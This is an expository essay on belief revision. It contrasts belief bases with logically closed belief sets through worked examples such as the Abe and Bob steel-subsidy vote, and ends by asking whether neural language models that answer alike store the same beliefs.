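# Belief bases, belief sets and whether systems that behave alike store the same beliefs

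## Stored beliefs, implied beliefs and how they change

Belief revision is the study of how a body of beliefs should change when new information arrives. It belongs to logic, philosophy and computer science, and researchers usually represent beliefs as sentences in a formal language. Sentences do not capture everything about believing, but they make it easy to separate the beliefs a person holds in their own right from those that merely follow from them. For example, the belief that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* implies that either Shakespeare or Charles Dickens wrote it, but nobody holds the second belief in its own right. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, which uses the term "merely derived" for such beliefs.

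Two believers can agree on every question today but store different beliefs, and one new fact can then make them disagree. Logicians worked out this possibility for idealised reasoners. It now arises for neural networks too, where nobody can simply look up what the system has stored.

### Belief bases and belief sets

Three sentences are enough to show the two central notions. They shorten an example with which Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, introduces the subject:

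- All European swans are white.
- The bird in the trap is a swan.
- The bird in the trap comes from Europe.

Suppose someone holds each of these in its own right. The list is then a belief base: a set of sentences held in their own right and not closed under logical consequence. "Not closed" means that some sentences follow from the list without being on it. Here are three of them:

- The bird in the trap is white.
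- The bird in the trap is a swan or a goose.
- All European swans other than the one in the trap are white.

Adding all of a belief base's logical consequences to it produces a belief set, which is a set of sentences that contains everything that follows logically from it. Logicians write Cn(A) for the logical closure of a set A, the set of all its logical consequences, so A is a belief set exactly when A = Cn(A). Belief sets are infinite because one can keep adding "or" clauses to a sentence, so no database or brain could store each sentence separately.

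The closure operation obeys three conditions. Everything in A is also in Cn(A) (inclusion). If all of A is in B, then all of Cn(A) is in Cn(B), so adding premises never removes a conclusion (monotony). Closing a set a second time adds nothing, so Cn(Cn(A)) = Cn(A) (iteration). Each base has one closure, but many bases can share the same closure.

### Expansion, contraction and revision

The standard theory recognises three ways for beliefs to change. One is expansion, which adds a sentence and removes nothing. A belief set K has to be closed again after the addition, so its expansion by a sentence p is K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}), where ∪ joins two sets. Expanding a base only requires adding p to the list. Expansion causes trouble for a belief set when p contradicts something already in it. In classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, so the expanded set contains every sentence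 in the language.

Contraction is giving up a sentence without accepting its negation. Someone who stops believing that the bird in the trap is white need not start believing that it has some other colour. The believer can't just delete "The bird in the trap is white" from the base, because it isn't stored there; it follows from the three sentences that are. To give it up, the believer must drop at least one of the three, and to lose no more than necessary, exactly one. There are three possible results, each keeping two of the original sentences. Logicians call these results remainders, which are the largest subsets of the base that do not imply the unwanted sentence.

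Gärdenfors stresses that logic does not favour one remainder over another. The believer also needs a change policy, a rule or ranking for choosing which beliefs to give up. He proposes ranking beliefs by their "epistemic entrenchment" and giving up the least entrenched.

Bases and belief sets already behave differently here. Suppose the believer gives up the generalisation about European swans. In a belief set, "All European swans other than the one in the trap are white" is a member like any other, and somebody has to decide whether it stays. In a base it was never a member, so it disappears along with its support. (A related dispute, over whether putting a belief back after removing it should restore everything lost, also turns on which of the two one is working with.)

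Revision is accepting a new sentence and giving up whatever is needed to stay consistent. If the bird turns out to be black, the believer must accept that it is not white and make room for that. The Levi identity, which takes its name from the philosopher Isaac Levi, builds revision out of the other two operations. Writing ÷ for contraction, ∗ for revision and ¬p for "not p", it reads:

K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

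Revision by p is identical to contraction by not-p followed by the addition of p. The order of this identity matters for belief sets, because adding p first to a set that contains not-p would produce the entire language, and the person's original beliefs could no longer be recovered. The reverse order works for a belief base, because an inconsistent base still records which beliefs the person started with. Levi (1999), in *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?*, treats expansion and contraction as the genuine changes and revision as derivative. Gärdenfors disagrees, though both accept the identity.

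### Abe and Bob

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the standard example of two bases with the same closure, which is about a vote on steel subsidies. Let p be "The Liberal Party will support the proposal to subsidise the steel industry" and q be "Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for the proposal". The formula p↔q ("p if and only if q") is true when p and q are both true or both false.

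Abe's base is {p, q}, and Bob's is {p, p↔q}. For example, Abe might have heard Ms Smith announce her vote, while Bob knows only that she votes with her party.

Abe's and Bob's bases, A and B, have the same closure. Abe believes p and q, which together imply p↔q, so everything in B follows from A. Bob believes p and p↔q, which together imply q, so everything in A follows from B. Since A is contained in Cn(B), Cn(A) is contained in Cn(Cn(B)) by monotony, and Cn(Cn(B)) equals Cn(B) by iteration. The same argument with A and B swapped shows that Cn(B) is contained in Cn(A), so Cn(A) = Cn(B). Abe and Bob will therefore both answer yes when asked whether the party will support the proposal, whether Ms Smith will vote for it, or whether she will do as the party does.

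Both now learn and accept that the party will not support the proposal, so each must revise by ¬p. Under the Levi identity, each must first contract by the negation of ¬p, which is p.

Abe needs the largest part of {p, q} that does not imply p, and the only candidate is {q}. Adding ¬p gives {¬p, q}, so Abe still believes that Ms Smith will vote for the proposal.

Bob needs the largest part of {p, p↔q} that does not imply p. The biconditional p↔q does not imply p, since it is also true when p and q are both false, so Bob is left with {p↔q}. Adding ¬p gives {¬p, p↔q}. These two sentences imply ¬q, so Bob now believes that Ms Smith will not vote for the proposal.

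The table sets out the four possible situations. A "yes" means that every sentence in the base is true in that situation.

| p | q | Abe before | Bob before | Abe after | Bob after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | yes | yes | no | no |
| true | false | no | no | no | no |
| false | true | no | no | yes | no |
| false | false | no | no | no | yes |

The two bases leave open exactly the same situation before the news, but different ones afterwards. Neither man made a mistake or had a choice, since each contraction had only one possible outcome.

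Two bases are statically equivalent when they have the same logical closure, and so represent the same beliefs now. They are dynamically equivalent when they also yield the same beliefs after every change. Abe's and Bob's bases are statically but not dynamically equivalent. Dynamic equivalence is much harder to establish than to refute, because a single diverging change refutes it, but however many changes match, the next one could still diverge.

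The difference between the two men's belief bases can only show when they have to give up a belief. Suppose they had learned something compatible with all they believed, such as that the vote is on a Tuesday. Both would have expanded their bases, and expanding two statically equivalent bases by the same sentences, however many, always leaves them statically equivalent. This follows from the three conditions on Cn.

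Even then, the difference between Abe and Bob may not show. Suppose the news had been that Ms Smith will vote against the proposal, so that both men must revise by ¬q. Abe drops q, keeps p and ends with {p, ¬q}. Bob's base must stop implying q, so he must give up either p↔q or p. If he decides that Ms Smith is less loyal than he had thought, he gives up p↔q and ends with {p, ¬q}, exactly like Abe, so this news alone would not distinguish them. If he trusts her loyalty, he gives up p and concludes that the party has turned against the proposal. Bob's base does not determine which belief he gives up, so he also needs a change policy.

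### What a belief set describes

A set containing every consequence of a person's beliefs is a poor description of anyone's mind. If it were accurate, a child who has learned the axioms of arithmetic would believe all the theorems that follow from them. The usual defence is that the idealisation keeps the mathematics manageable. Levi defends it differently, interpreting a belief set as what an agent is committed to believing, whether or not the agent actually believes it.

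In Levi's example, Jones fully believes that Bill is Joe's father and then learns that Joe is married to Sue. Jones is now committed to believing that Bill is Sue's father-in-law, though this may not have occurred to him yet. When it does, he fulfills his commitments better, but the commitments themselves stay the same. Poor memory, limited powers of calculation and emotional disturbance can all leave a commitment unfulfilled, and Levi holds that the agent is obliged to do better where possible. His theory is prescriptive. It compares one state of commitment with another, as an economist compares two equilibria, and doesn't describe the psychological path between them.

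An agent can actually believe something without holding it in its own right. Once Jones has worked out that Bill is Sue's father-in-law, Jones actually believes it and will say so if asked. But the belief is derived, and Jones would lose it on learning that Joe and Sue had never married. The example therefore fits imperfectly with a view that *Choice revision on belief bases* (2018) attributes to Levi's earlier work, in which the belief set is what an agent is committed to and the base is what the agent actually believes. This is a reason to define a base as the beliefs "held in their own right" rather than those "actually believed".

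Levi's distinction also shows why an observer cannot directly see whether two bases are statically equivalent. Static equivalence is a relation between the bases' closures, but an observer sees only answers. Jones's answers changed when he made the connection, though his commitments stayed the same. Similarly, two imperfect reasoners with the same closure may disagree because one of them has not thought things through. Reasoners may also have different closures even if they agree on every question anyone has asked.

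### Where the theory came from

Belief revision became a subject of its own in the 1980s, out of one line of work in computing and another in philosophy. Programmers had always needed ways to update a database without leaving contradictions in it. Jon Doyle's truth maintenance systems, which became widely known through a 1979 paper, dealt with this by recording which beliefs depended on which, so that a program could trace what to withdraw when a support failed. An earlier summary, Doyle (1977), in *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving*, calls the method a "non-monotonic dependency system". ("Non-monotonic" means that new information can remove an old conclusion, which cannot happen with Cn.)

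In philosophy, Levi set out many of the problems and much of the formal framework during the 1970s. Carlos Alchourrón and David Makinson had been studying changes in legal codes, where repealing one provision raises the question of what happens to everything that depended on it. Peter Gärdenfors had come to belief change through conditional sentences. *On the logic of theory change* (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, 1985) gave the field its standard model, called AGM after their initials. The model contracts a belief set by selecting the best remainders and keeping only what they have in common. The paper shows that this procedure matches a short list of general requirements on rational contraction.

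The AGM model uses belief sets, a choice that soon drew objections. Gärdenfors lists Makinson, Sven Ove Hansson, Bernhard Nebel and André Fuhrmann, in work dated from 1985 to 1991, as arguing that some beliefs have no independent standing and are only inferred from more basic ones. A belief set does not distinguish the two kinds. These critics added that in practice people revise a finite base and never the infinite set it generates. The abstract of the 1985 AGM paper had already mentioned contracting one of a theory's "axiomatic bases" instead of the theory itself. Bases also appealed to programmers because they can be stored in a computer. In their survey *From Doyle to AGM*, Almeida and Casals (2026) argue that the theory of belief bases is now mature enough to build into working agents.

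### Weights, input text and fine-tuning

An agent of that kind would have a list in its memory, and an engineer could check whether q was on it. The most capable AI systems now in use have no such list. They are built on language models, which are neural networks that take in text and compute a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. To answer a question, the program picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats.

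Information can get into a language model by two routes. One is through its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's outputs. A large model has many billions of them. During training, a program shows the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction with the word that actually came next, and shifts the weights slightly to make that word more probable. The program repeats this over an enormous body of text. No step writes a sentence into the model. If the finished model reliably completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", that is the combined effect of a great many weights, most of which also help complete sentences about other things. The model has no separate entry for this fact that someone could delete, and nothing marks which information it holds in its own right and which it derives.

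The other route is the input text, which includes the question, any documents that come with it and the conversation so far. A frozen model, a network whose weights no longer change, takes in new information only in this way. The input resembles a belief base in that it consists mostly or entirely of sentences, but the model may not believe all of them. A user can paste in a novel, a false rumour, a question or two contradictory witness statements, and the model may rely on some of this and disregard the rest. Its answer also depends on the weights, which the input does not change, so the model loses whatever it took from the text once the text is removed.

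Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network, which changes its weights. It does not match any of the three operations defined above. Fine-tuning a model on the statement that the Liberal Party will oppose the subsidy makes certain outputs more probable, but no step in the procedure locates and removes the old belief or determines what should happen to the belief about Ms Smith.

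So there are two ways to give a language model the news that Abe and Bob received, and they need not have the same effect. Researchers tend to study them separately. For example, *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) examines what happens when later input withdraws the support for an earlier conclusion. It treats changes to what the weights encode as a related but separate matter, which includes model editing (a targeted change to a network's weights meant to alter one fact) and unlearning (training meant to remove a piece of knowledge or a skill).

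Even a single frozen model can give the same answer in two cases and then respond differently to new evidence. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) notes that a model can reach the same prediction by seeing a run of outcomes, reading a summary of them, or being told the rate at which they occur. The study then continues the input in different ways to test how easily new evidence shifts the prediction. In one comparison, the model had been told a rate, and two questions that should have had the same answer gave very different results. Under one question no amount of evidence moved the model, while under the other the stated rate counted for as much as 54 observations. These results concern how firmly a model holds a belief, and they show that its current answer is a poor guide to its next one. They don't show that two networks with different weights can be an Abe and a Bob, because the differences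 come from the input and the wording of the question.

### The question

Suppose two systems give the same answers today but would give different answers after learning one new fact. There are five main views on whether they store different beliefs, and each is easiest to understand through the steel vote.

- They do, because what a system holds independently is part of what it believes. Abe has a belief about Ms Smith's vote that stands by itself, and Bob's hangs on a belief about the party.
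- They do not. Abe and Bob have the same beliefs and different change policies: when q and p↔q cannot both survive, Abe keeps the first and Bob the second.
- Beliefs are patterns in behaviour, including behaviour in circumstances that have not come up. Abe and Bob differ because they would react differently to the news, and if two systems matched in every such reaction, nothing further could differ.
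- It depends on what goes on inside. The beliefs differ if separate internal states produce Abe's answers about the party and about Ms Smith, while a single state lies behind both of Bob's.
- For neural networks the question rests on a mistake, since a network has no separate beliefs that could be stored in one arrangement or another.

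## The view that what is held independently matters

The case for belief bases starts from the idea that if someone believes one thing only because of another, they should give up the first belief when they give up the second. Nebel (1989), in *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Belief Revision*, gives an example from fault-finding. A technician believes that a device is working and that if it is working, its output is 5 volts, and so concludes that the output is 5 volts. Then the device turns out to be defective. This doesn't contradict the belief about the voltage, since a defective device might still put out 5 volts. But the technician had no other reason for that belief and should give it up.

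A belief base needs no extra mechanism to drop a conclusion when the belief supporting it is given up. Let a be "the device is working" and b be "the output is 5 volts", and let the base be {a, a→b}, where a→b means "if a then b". Giving up a leaves {a→b}, which does not imply b. A theory that works on the belief set and is designed to keep as many of its members as possible will probably keep b.

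André Fuhrmann turned the thought into a general rule, the filtering condition. If someone retracts y from a base to stop it implying x, the contracted beliefs should include nothing that the person believed "just because" of y. In *Just Because*, Rott points out that this phrase is ambiguous. For example, someone with the base {p, p→q, q} holds q independently and could also derive it. Whether they believe "q or r" just because of q depends on what q means. If it means the item in the base, they don't, because deleting that item leaves p and p→q, which still imply q. If it means the belief, however supported, they do, because no part of the base implies "q or r" without also implying q. Rott finds the second reading more adequate, and it fits contraction better, since contraction has to remove the belief and not just one entry.

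### Truth maintenance

Doyle's truth maintenance system gets the same effect by keeping records. Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, describes it as a collection of nodes and reasons. A node stands for something the larger program might conclude, and at any moment it is either "in" (currently believed) or "out". A reason has three parts:

- an inlist of nodes that must be in;
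- an outlist of nodes that must be out;
- a consequent, the node that must be in when both lists are satisfied.

Every node that is "in" must have a non-circular chain of reasons behind it, so two nodes cannot be each other's only support.

Adding a fault light to Nebel's device illustrates this. One reason has "the fault light is on" in its outlist and "the device is working" as its consequent, so the program assumes that the device works unless the light is on. Another has "the device is working" in its inlist and "the output is 5 volts" as its consequent. At first nothing supports the claim that the light is on, so that node is out and the other two are in. When the light comes on, the user enters this as a premise, which is a reason with two empty lists, and the node for the light goes in. The node for the device working then loses its support and goes out, and so does the node for the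 voltage. The voltage node would have stayed in if someone had also recorded a voltmeter reading as a separate reason for it.

To contract by a node, the system removes all the reasons for it. Contradictions need a separate procedure because the program has no access to what its nodes mean, so the user must mark which ones represent contradictions. When a marked node goes in, the procedure traces the argument behind it back to assumptions like the one about the device, and defeats one of them. It never removes premises, so if the contradiction rests on premises alone, the system leaves it in place and continues.

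A base contains no such records. It lists sentences and leaves logic to determine what they support, which can produce a different result. Suppose a base is {p, p→q, r, r→q}, and the believer has derived q only from p and p→q. If the believer gives up p, the base still implies q through r. Doyle's program, having recorded only the first derivation, would mark q as out until someone drew the other inference. Pollock and Gillies, in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, argue that a theory of revision must consult the arguments behind an agent's beliefs as well as the beliefs and their logical relations. Bases only partly meet this demand, since they determine which arguments are available but not which one the believer used.

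The approach also faces a psychological objection. In experiments, people rarely remember the reasons for their beliefs, and they often keep a belief after its original evidence has been discredited. The philosopher Gilbert Harman and Gärdenfors both count this against theories that make beliefs depend on reasons. Doyle replies that the aim was to build useful machines, which need not reason as people do. That is a fair answer for an engineer, but it doesn't help anyone who wants bases to describe human believers. They could reply instead that a person who forgets why they believe q, but goes on believing it, now holds q in its own right. Formally, the person has expanded the base by a sentence they already believed, which changes the base but not the belief set.

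### Contracting a base

Remainders, which the swan example introduced informally, have an exact definition. A set X is a remainder of a base A with respect to p when it meets three conditions:

- X is part of A;
- X does not imply p;
- every larger part of A that contains X does imply p.

Logicians write A⊥p for the set of all such remainders. A remainder must not imply p, even if p itself has been removed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the base {p, p∧q, p∨q, p↔q}, where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ↔ means "if and only if". Its remainders with respect to p are {p∨q} and {p↔q}. No remainder can include both p∨q and p↔q, because together they imply p.

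The AGM procedure, which selects the best remainders and keeps what they share, works on bases too. Its name is partial meet contraction, and the rule that makes the choice is a selection function. In one limiting case, maxichoice contraction, the function always selects a single remainder. In the other, full meet contraction, it selects them all. (A logical truth has no remainders, since even the empty set implies it, and trying to contract by one changes nothing.)

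Both limiting cases give bad results on belief sets, as Nebel shows. Suppose Abe, whose base is {p, q}, learns that p is false and revises his whole belief set. Under full meet contraction, he ends up believing only ¬p and its consequences, so he loses his belief about Ms Smith. Under maxichoice, he ends up with an opinion on every question the language can express, including ones he had never considered. If he contracts his base instead, there is only one remainder, {q}, so both procedures give the sensible answer.

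Hansson proved that four postulates characterise partial meet contraction on bases. Every partial meet contraction satisfies all four, and every operation that satisfies all four is a partial meet contraction. Writing A÷p for the contracted base, they are:

- **Success.** If p is not a logical truth, A÷p does not imply p.
- **Inclusion.** A÷p is part of A, so contraction adds nothing.
- **Relevance.** If the believer gives up a sentence q from A, then there is some set A′, containing A÷p and contained in A, that does not imply p but would imply it with q added.
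- **Uniformity.** If exactly the same parts of A imply p as imply q, then A÷p = A÷q.

Relevance allows a sentence to be removed only if keeping it would have helped bring p back. Uniformity makes the result of giving up a belief depend on which subsets of the base imply it. In Abe's base {p, q}, for example, only the whole set implies p∧q, and the same is true of p↔q, so giving up either one must leave him with the same base.

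Hansson also devised kernel contraction, which starts from the parts of the base that imply p instead of from remainders, which are as large as possible without implying p. A p-kernel is a part of the base that implies p but would no longer do so if any sentence were removed from it. To stop the base implying p, the believer has to give up at least one sentence from every p-kernel. An incision function selects the sentences to give up, and kernel contraction removes them.

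Every partial meet contraction on a base is also a kernel contraction, but some kernel contractions are not partial meet contractions. *On the Link between Partial Meet, Kernel, and Infra Contraction* (Booth, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) repeats an example of Hansson's in which the base is {p, p∨q, p↔q} and the believer gives up p∧q. The kernels are {p, p↔q} and {p∨q, p↔q}. Removing p↔q is enough to break both, but an incision function can also remove p∨q, which leaves {p}. No partial meet contraction produces {p}, because the remainders are {p, p∨q} and {p↔q}. These share no elements, so the only possible results are the two remainders and the empty set.

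The loss of p∨q violates relevance because, with p still in place, restoring p∨q would not help to prove p∧q. Kernel contraction satisfies a weaker postulate, core-retainment, which requires only that the lost sentence would complete a proof of p∧q when added to some part of the original base, and p∨q does so when added to p↔q. The believer still believes p∨q, because p implies it, but now holds it only as a consequence of p and will lose it if p goes. Booth and colleagues still prefer the kernel method. They proved that a set is a possible result of kernel contraction exactly when it contains every sentence common to all the remainders and is itself contained in at least one of them.

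### Three bases with one closure

The steel vote example shows how finely bases distinguish between believers. Abe has separate grounds for thinking that the party will support the subsidy (p) and that Ms Smith will vote for it (q), so his base is {p, q}. Suppose Cora read both claims in a single report and holds them as one belief, so her base is {p∧q}. Dan has Abe's two beliefs, but a lobbyist has also told him that the party or Ms Smith, or both, will back the subsidy, so his base is {p, q, p∨q}. All three bases have the same closure, since each implies p∧q, which in turn implies everything in each base.

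Suppose all three use full meet contraction, which keeps only what all the remainders share. The table gives the results, with ∅ for the empty set.

| Base | After giving up p | After giving up p∧q |
|---|---|---|
| Abe: {p, q} | {q} | ∅ |
| Cora: {p∧q} | ∅ | ∅ |
| Dan: {p, q, p∨q} | {q, p∨q} | {p∨q} |

When they give up p, Abe and Dan each have one remainder and keep q. Cora loses everything because her only belief implies p. This contraction therefore distinguishes Cora from both men, but Abe and Dan still have the same belief set because q implies p∨q.

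Giving up p∧q means no longer believing that the party and Ms Smith will both come through. Abe's remainders are {p} and {q}, which have no belief in common, so he keeps neither. Cora again loses her only belief. Dan's remainders are {p, p∨q} and {q, p∨q}, so he keeps p∨q. This time Abe and Cora end up with the same result, and Dan's is different.

No single contraction tells all three apart. Apart from logical truths, p∧q has just seven consequences in terms of p and q, counting equivalent sentences as one: p∧q itself, p, q, p↔q, p∨q, p→q and q→p. Under full meet contraction, giving up any one of them leaves at least two of the three with the same belief set. A sequence of two contractions can tell them all apart. If all three give up p and then q, Cora's belief set differs from the others' after the first step, and after the second Abe is left with nothing while Dan still believes p∨q.

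These results also depend on the selection function. If Abe and Dan both trust the party more than Ms Smith, they both select the remainder that contains p when they give up p∧q. Abe is left with {p} and Dan with {p, p∨q}, which have the same closure. Dan's extra belief, p∨q, makes a difference here only if he declines to choose between p and q.

### Recovery

The AGM theory of belief sets includes a postulate called recovery, which says that removing a belief and then putting it back restores all the original beliefs. In symbols, K is contained in (K÷p) + p. This sometimes seems right, as when someone stops believing there is a dollar in their pocket, then believes it again, and appears to have all their original beliefs back.

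The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a case where the recovery postulate seems wrong. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son (p) and a daughter (q). A knowledgeable friend then says that the book is a historical novel, so the reader stops believing that Cleopatra had any child, which means contracting by p∨q. Later a reliable source reports that she did have a child. The reader should now believe p∨q and have no view on whether the child was a boy or a girl. But recovery implies that the reader would regain both original beliefs, that she had a son and that she had a daughter.

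Fermé (1998), in *On the Logic of Theory Change: Contraction without Recovery*, traces the problem to the sentence (p∨q)→(p∧q), "if Cleopatra had a child, she had both a son and a daughter". Nobody would think of this sentence as a belief, but it follows from p∧q, so it belongs to the reader's original belief set, and partial meet contraction cannot remove it.

The reason applies to every belief set. Let x be the belief to be given up and y any other member of the set. Then x→y follows from y, so it is a member too. Suppose some remainder left it out. Remainders are as large as they can be without implying x, so adding x→y to this one would make it imply x. It must therefore already imply (x→y)→x. But in classical logic that formula is equivalent to x, so the set already implied x and was not a remainder. Every remainder therefore contains x→y, and putting x back also restores y.

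Bases avoid this problem because they do not contain the conditional. The reader's base is {p, q}. Each sentence implies p∨q, so contracting by p∨q removes both, and adding p∨q to the empty base gives {p∨q}, as it should. But bases do not rule out recovery. Suppose another reader has learned independently that Cleopatra had either no children or children of both sexes, and has the base {p, p↔q}. Contracting by p∨q leaves {p↔q}, and learning that Cleopatra had a child then rightly restores both p and q.

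Logicians have found it difficult to drop recovery without adopting bases. Core-retainment looks weaker than recovery, but on belief sets it implies recovery. Severe withdrawal, another operation, avoids recovery but ties unrelated beliefs together. For any two beliefs that are not logical truths, there is at least one that cannot be given up without losing the other. If a scholar believes that the car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, she cannot be free to give up either one and keep the other. Fermé constructs an operation that removes the offending conditional directly, but it needs a function to select that conditional, and in the Cleopatra case the base supplies that information.

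Nebel's work shows that the dispute over recovery matters only when someone gives up a belief without accepting its negation. Nebel defines two contractions on bases, one that satisfies recovery and one that doesn't, and proves that they always lead to the same revisions. The extra sentences that recovery protects all follow from the negation of the belief given up. For example, "Cleopatra had no child" implies "if she had a child, she had both". Nebel also sees a practical use for recovery in databases, where people may need to undo a deletion.

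### Inconsistent bases

In classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence, so there is only one inconsistent belief set, but there are many inconsistent bases. Suppose one office file contains the sentences that a meeting is on Monday (m), that it is not on Monday (¬m), and that the room has a projector (r). Its base is {m, ¬m, r}. Another file has the base {m, r, ¬r}. The two bases have the same closure and so count as statically equivalent, although the first contains a contradiction about the day and the second contains one about the projector.

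The difference matters when somebody tries to repair the files. Logicians call the repair of an inconsistent base consolidation and define it as contraction by a sentence that is always false. The first file's remainders, {m, r} and {¬m, r}, share r, while the second's, {m, r} and {m, ¬r}, share m. A clerk who had only the belief set could not tell which file it came from.

Bases also let a believer accept a report provisionally and weigh it afterwards. In semi-revision, the believer adds the new sentence to the base, even if it contradicts what is already there, and then consolidates the base by restoring consistency, perhaps by removing the new sentence. With a belief set, any contradictory sentence would lead to the same result, regardless of what the believer had believed before.

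*Structured belief bases* (2002) argues that any theory of real beliefs can hardly avoid cases like {m, ¬m}. That seems right, but bases are not the only way to represent such cases. *A Semantics for Hyperintensional Belief Revision Based on Information Bases* (Bozdag, 2022) uses a weaker logic in which a contradiction does not imply everything. In such a logic, even closed sets can contain different contradictions, so this part of the case for bases depends on classical logic.

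### The objection from syntax

Cora lost her belief about Ms Smith because her base contained one sentence where Abe's contained two. A critic could object that the loss depends only on how the beliefs were written down. The logician Nuel Belnap called this dependence "notational bondage" and wanted theorists to break compound sentences into their parts before revision. Nebel, who defends base revision, concedes that it is implausible for contracting {a∧b} by a to leave the empty set. He sets such cases aside and says that choosing the right form for the premises is a central task that comes before any revision.

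The objection is weaker than it looks, because most differences in wording have no effect. Nebel points out that replacing each sentence in a base with a logically equivalent one never changes what the believer ends up believing. Cora could write q∧p, or "it is not the case that either p or q is false", and end up with the same beliefs. The result depends on how the content is divided into separate items.

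That division can reflect something real. Nicholas Rescher replied to Belnap that listing two sentences differs from joining them with "and", and Rott agrees. If p and q are separate items, one can be given up without the other, whereas giving up the single item p∧q means losing both, as might happen with two claims from the same report. Rott would therefore forbid any tidying of a base, even the removal of redundant sentences, which is good practice with a set of axioms. Dan's p∨q is redundant because p implies it, but it records what the lobbyist told him and is all he has left when he can no longer trust p∧q.

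This reply works only if there is a fact about which beliefs a person holds separately, which a base can represent correctly or incorrectly. A database designer can choose which sentences to store separately, but nobody makes that choice for a person, and the formal theory includes no account of what would make Cora's belief one belief and Abe's two. Without such an account, the critic can still say that {p, q} and {p∧q} are two ways of writing down the same state of mind.

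### Bases and foundationalism

Foundationalism is the view that justified beliefs rest on basic ones that need no support from other beliefs. Coherentists hold that beliefs justify one another by fitting together. Researchers have mostly assumed that belief bases belong with foundationalism and belief sets with coherentism, and even Rott finds a "foundationalist flavour" in base revision. If the pairing were right, every objection to foundationalism would also be an objection to bases.

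The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that coherentists have as much reason as anyone to distinguish merely derived beliefs from those held independently. Coherentists say that all beliefs help to justify others, but they hardly mean to include "Either Paris or Rome is the capital of France", which people believe only because they believe that Paris is. Putting a sentence in a belief base also does not mean that it is certain or that it justifies itself. The believer may give it up at any time, and other members of the base may support it. For example, p and p→q support q in the base {p, p→q, q}.

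Doyle similarly points out that a program can store reasons and consult them only when convenient, as some later systems do. It can also imitate Harman's principle that people may keep a belief until they have a special reason to drop it. To do this, the programmer enters each belief with a reason that holds unless someone has directly challenged that belief. The belief then survives the loss of its original support, as a coherentist would want. *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* goes further and proves that the two theories are mathematically equivalent.

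## The view that the difference lies in the policy for change

Defenders of belief sets say that Abe and Bob hold the same beliefs but have different policies for changing them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of this reply, Abe's way of selecting beliefs gives q priority over p↔q, and Bob's does the opposite.

Bases need policies too, which supports this reply. Bob needed one to decide what to give up when the news was about Ms Smith. Anyone who works with bases therefore needs both a base and a policy, whereas the AGM model requires only a belief set and a policy.

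### Selecting remainders

In the AGM model, the policy is the selection function, written γ, which picks the best of the belief set's remainders. The contraction keeps what these have in common:

K ÷ p = ⋂γ(K⊥p)

Suppose the language contains only p, q and their combinations. The belief set that Abe and Bob share then has two remainders with respect to p, Cn({q}) and Cn({p↔q}). Abe's function selects the first, so he keeps q and still expects Ms Smith to vote for the subsidy after he accepts ¬p. Bob's function selects the second, so he keeps p↔q and expects her to vote against it. A third believer might select both remainders and so keep only what they share, which is p→q and its consequences. After learning ¬p, that believer would have no opinion about how Ms Smith will vote.

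The definition also permits erratic policies, since a function's choice for one sentence can be unrelated to its choice for another. An orderly function always picks the best remainders according to one fixed ranking, and the resulting contractions satisfy two further postulates. Conjunctive overlap says that a belief that survives giving up p, and also survives giving up q, survives giving up p∧q. Conjunctive inclusion says that if giving up p∧q removes p, then every belief that survives giving up p∧q also survives giving up p.

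### Epistemic entrenchment

Gärdenfors's own proposal ranks beliefs instead of remainders. A belief is more entrenched the more useful it is in inquiry and deliberation, so a law of nature will usually outrank a report of a single fact. Writing p ≤ q for "p is at most as entrenched as q" and p < q for "p is less entrenched than q", the ranking must meet five conditions:

- **Transitivity.** If p ≤ q and q ≤ r, then p ≤ r.
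- **Dominance.** If p implies q, then p ≤ q, since nobody can give up q and keep p.
- **Conjunctiveness.** Either p ≤ p∧q or q ≤ p∧q, since giving up p∧q means giving up p or q.
- **Minimality.** If the belief set is consistent, the sentences outside it are exactly those that rank lowest.
- **Maximality.** Only logical truths rank highest.

The ranking determines what contraction removes. Unless p is a logical truth, a belief q survives contraction by p exactly when p < p∨q.

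Rott and Pagnucco (1997), in *Severe Withdrawal (and Recovery)*, find this rule hard to understand, and it does seem odd that whether the believer keeps q should depend on p∨q. The reason for the rule is that someone who gives up p begins to take seriously some situations in which p is false. If p∨q is still true in all of those situations, q must be true in them too, so the believer has no reason to drop it.

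Abe thinks Ms Smith would vote for the subsidy even if the party opposed it, so he would keep p∨q after giving up p. For him, p is therefore less entrenched than p∨q (p < p∨q), and he keeps q. Bob thinks she would oppose the subsidy if the party did. For him, p∨q is no more entrenched than p, so he gives up q. He keeps p↔q, however, because for him p < p∨(p↔q).

### Possible worlds

Adam Grove described the same policies by ranking possible worlds instead of sentences. A possible world is a complete description of how things might be, and a belief set corresponds to the set of worlds in which every belief in it is true. The remaining worlds are arranged around this set in concentric spheres, with the more plausible ones closer in. To give up p, the believer adds to this set the closest worlds in which p is false. To revise by ¬p, the believer replaces the set with those worlds.

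With two sentences there are only four worlds. The table ranks them for Abe, Bob and Cora, who holds p∧q as a single belief. A lower number means a closer world.

| World | Abe | Bob | Cora |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, q | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| p, ¬q | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ¬p, q | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ¬p, ¬q | 2 | 1 | 1 |

When Abe gives up p, he admits the world (¬p, q), so he now considers two worlds possible, and q is true in both. Bob admits (¬p, ¬q) instead, so p↔q is true in both of his. If they then accept ¬p, they rule out (p, q), so Abe believes q and Bob believes ¬q. Their bases gave the same results, but this method doesn't need bases. Cora admits both of the worlds in which p is false, so after the news she has no opinion about Ms Smith.

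The numbers also determine each belief's entrenchment, which is the number of the closest world where the belief is false. For Abe, p has entrenchment 1 and p∨q has entrenchment 2. Grove proved that contraction by spheres gives the same results as contraction by an orderly selection function, and contraction by entrenchment gives the same results as both.

### Withdrawing a belief and reinstating it

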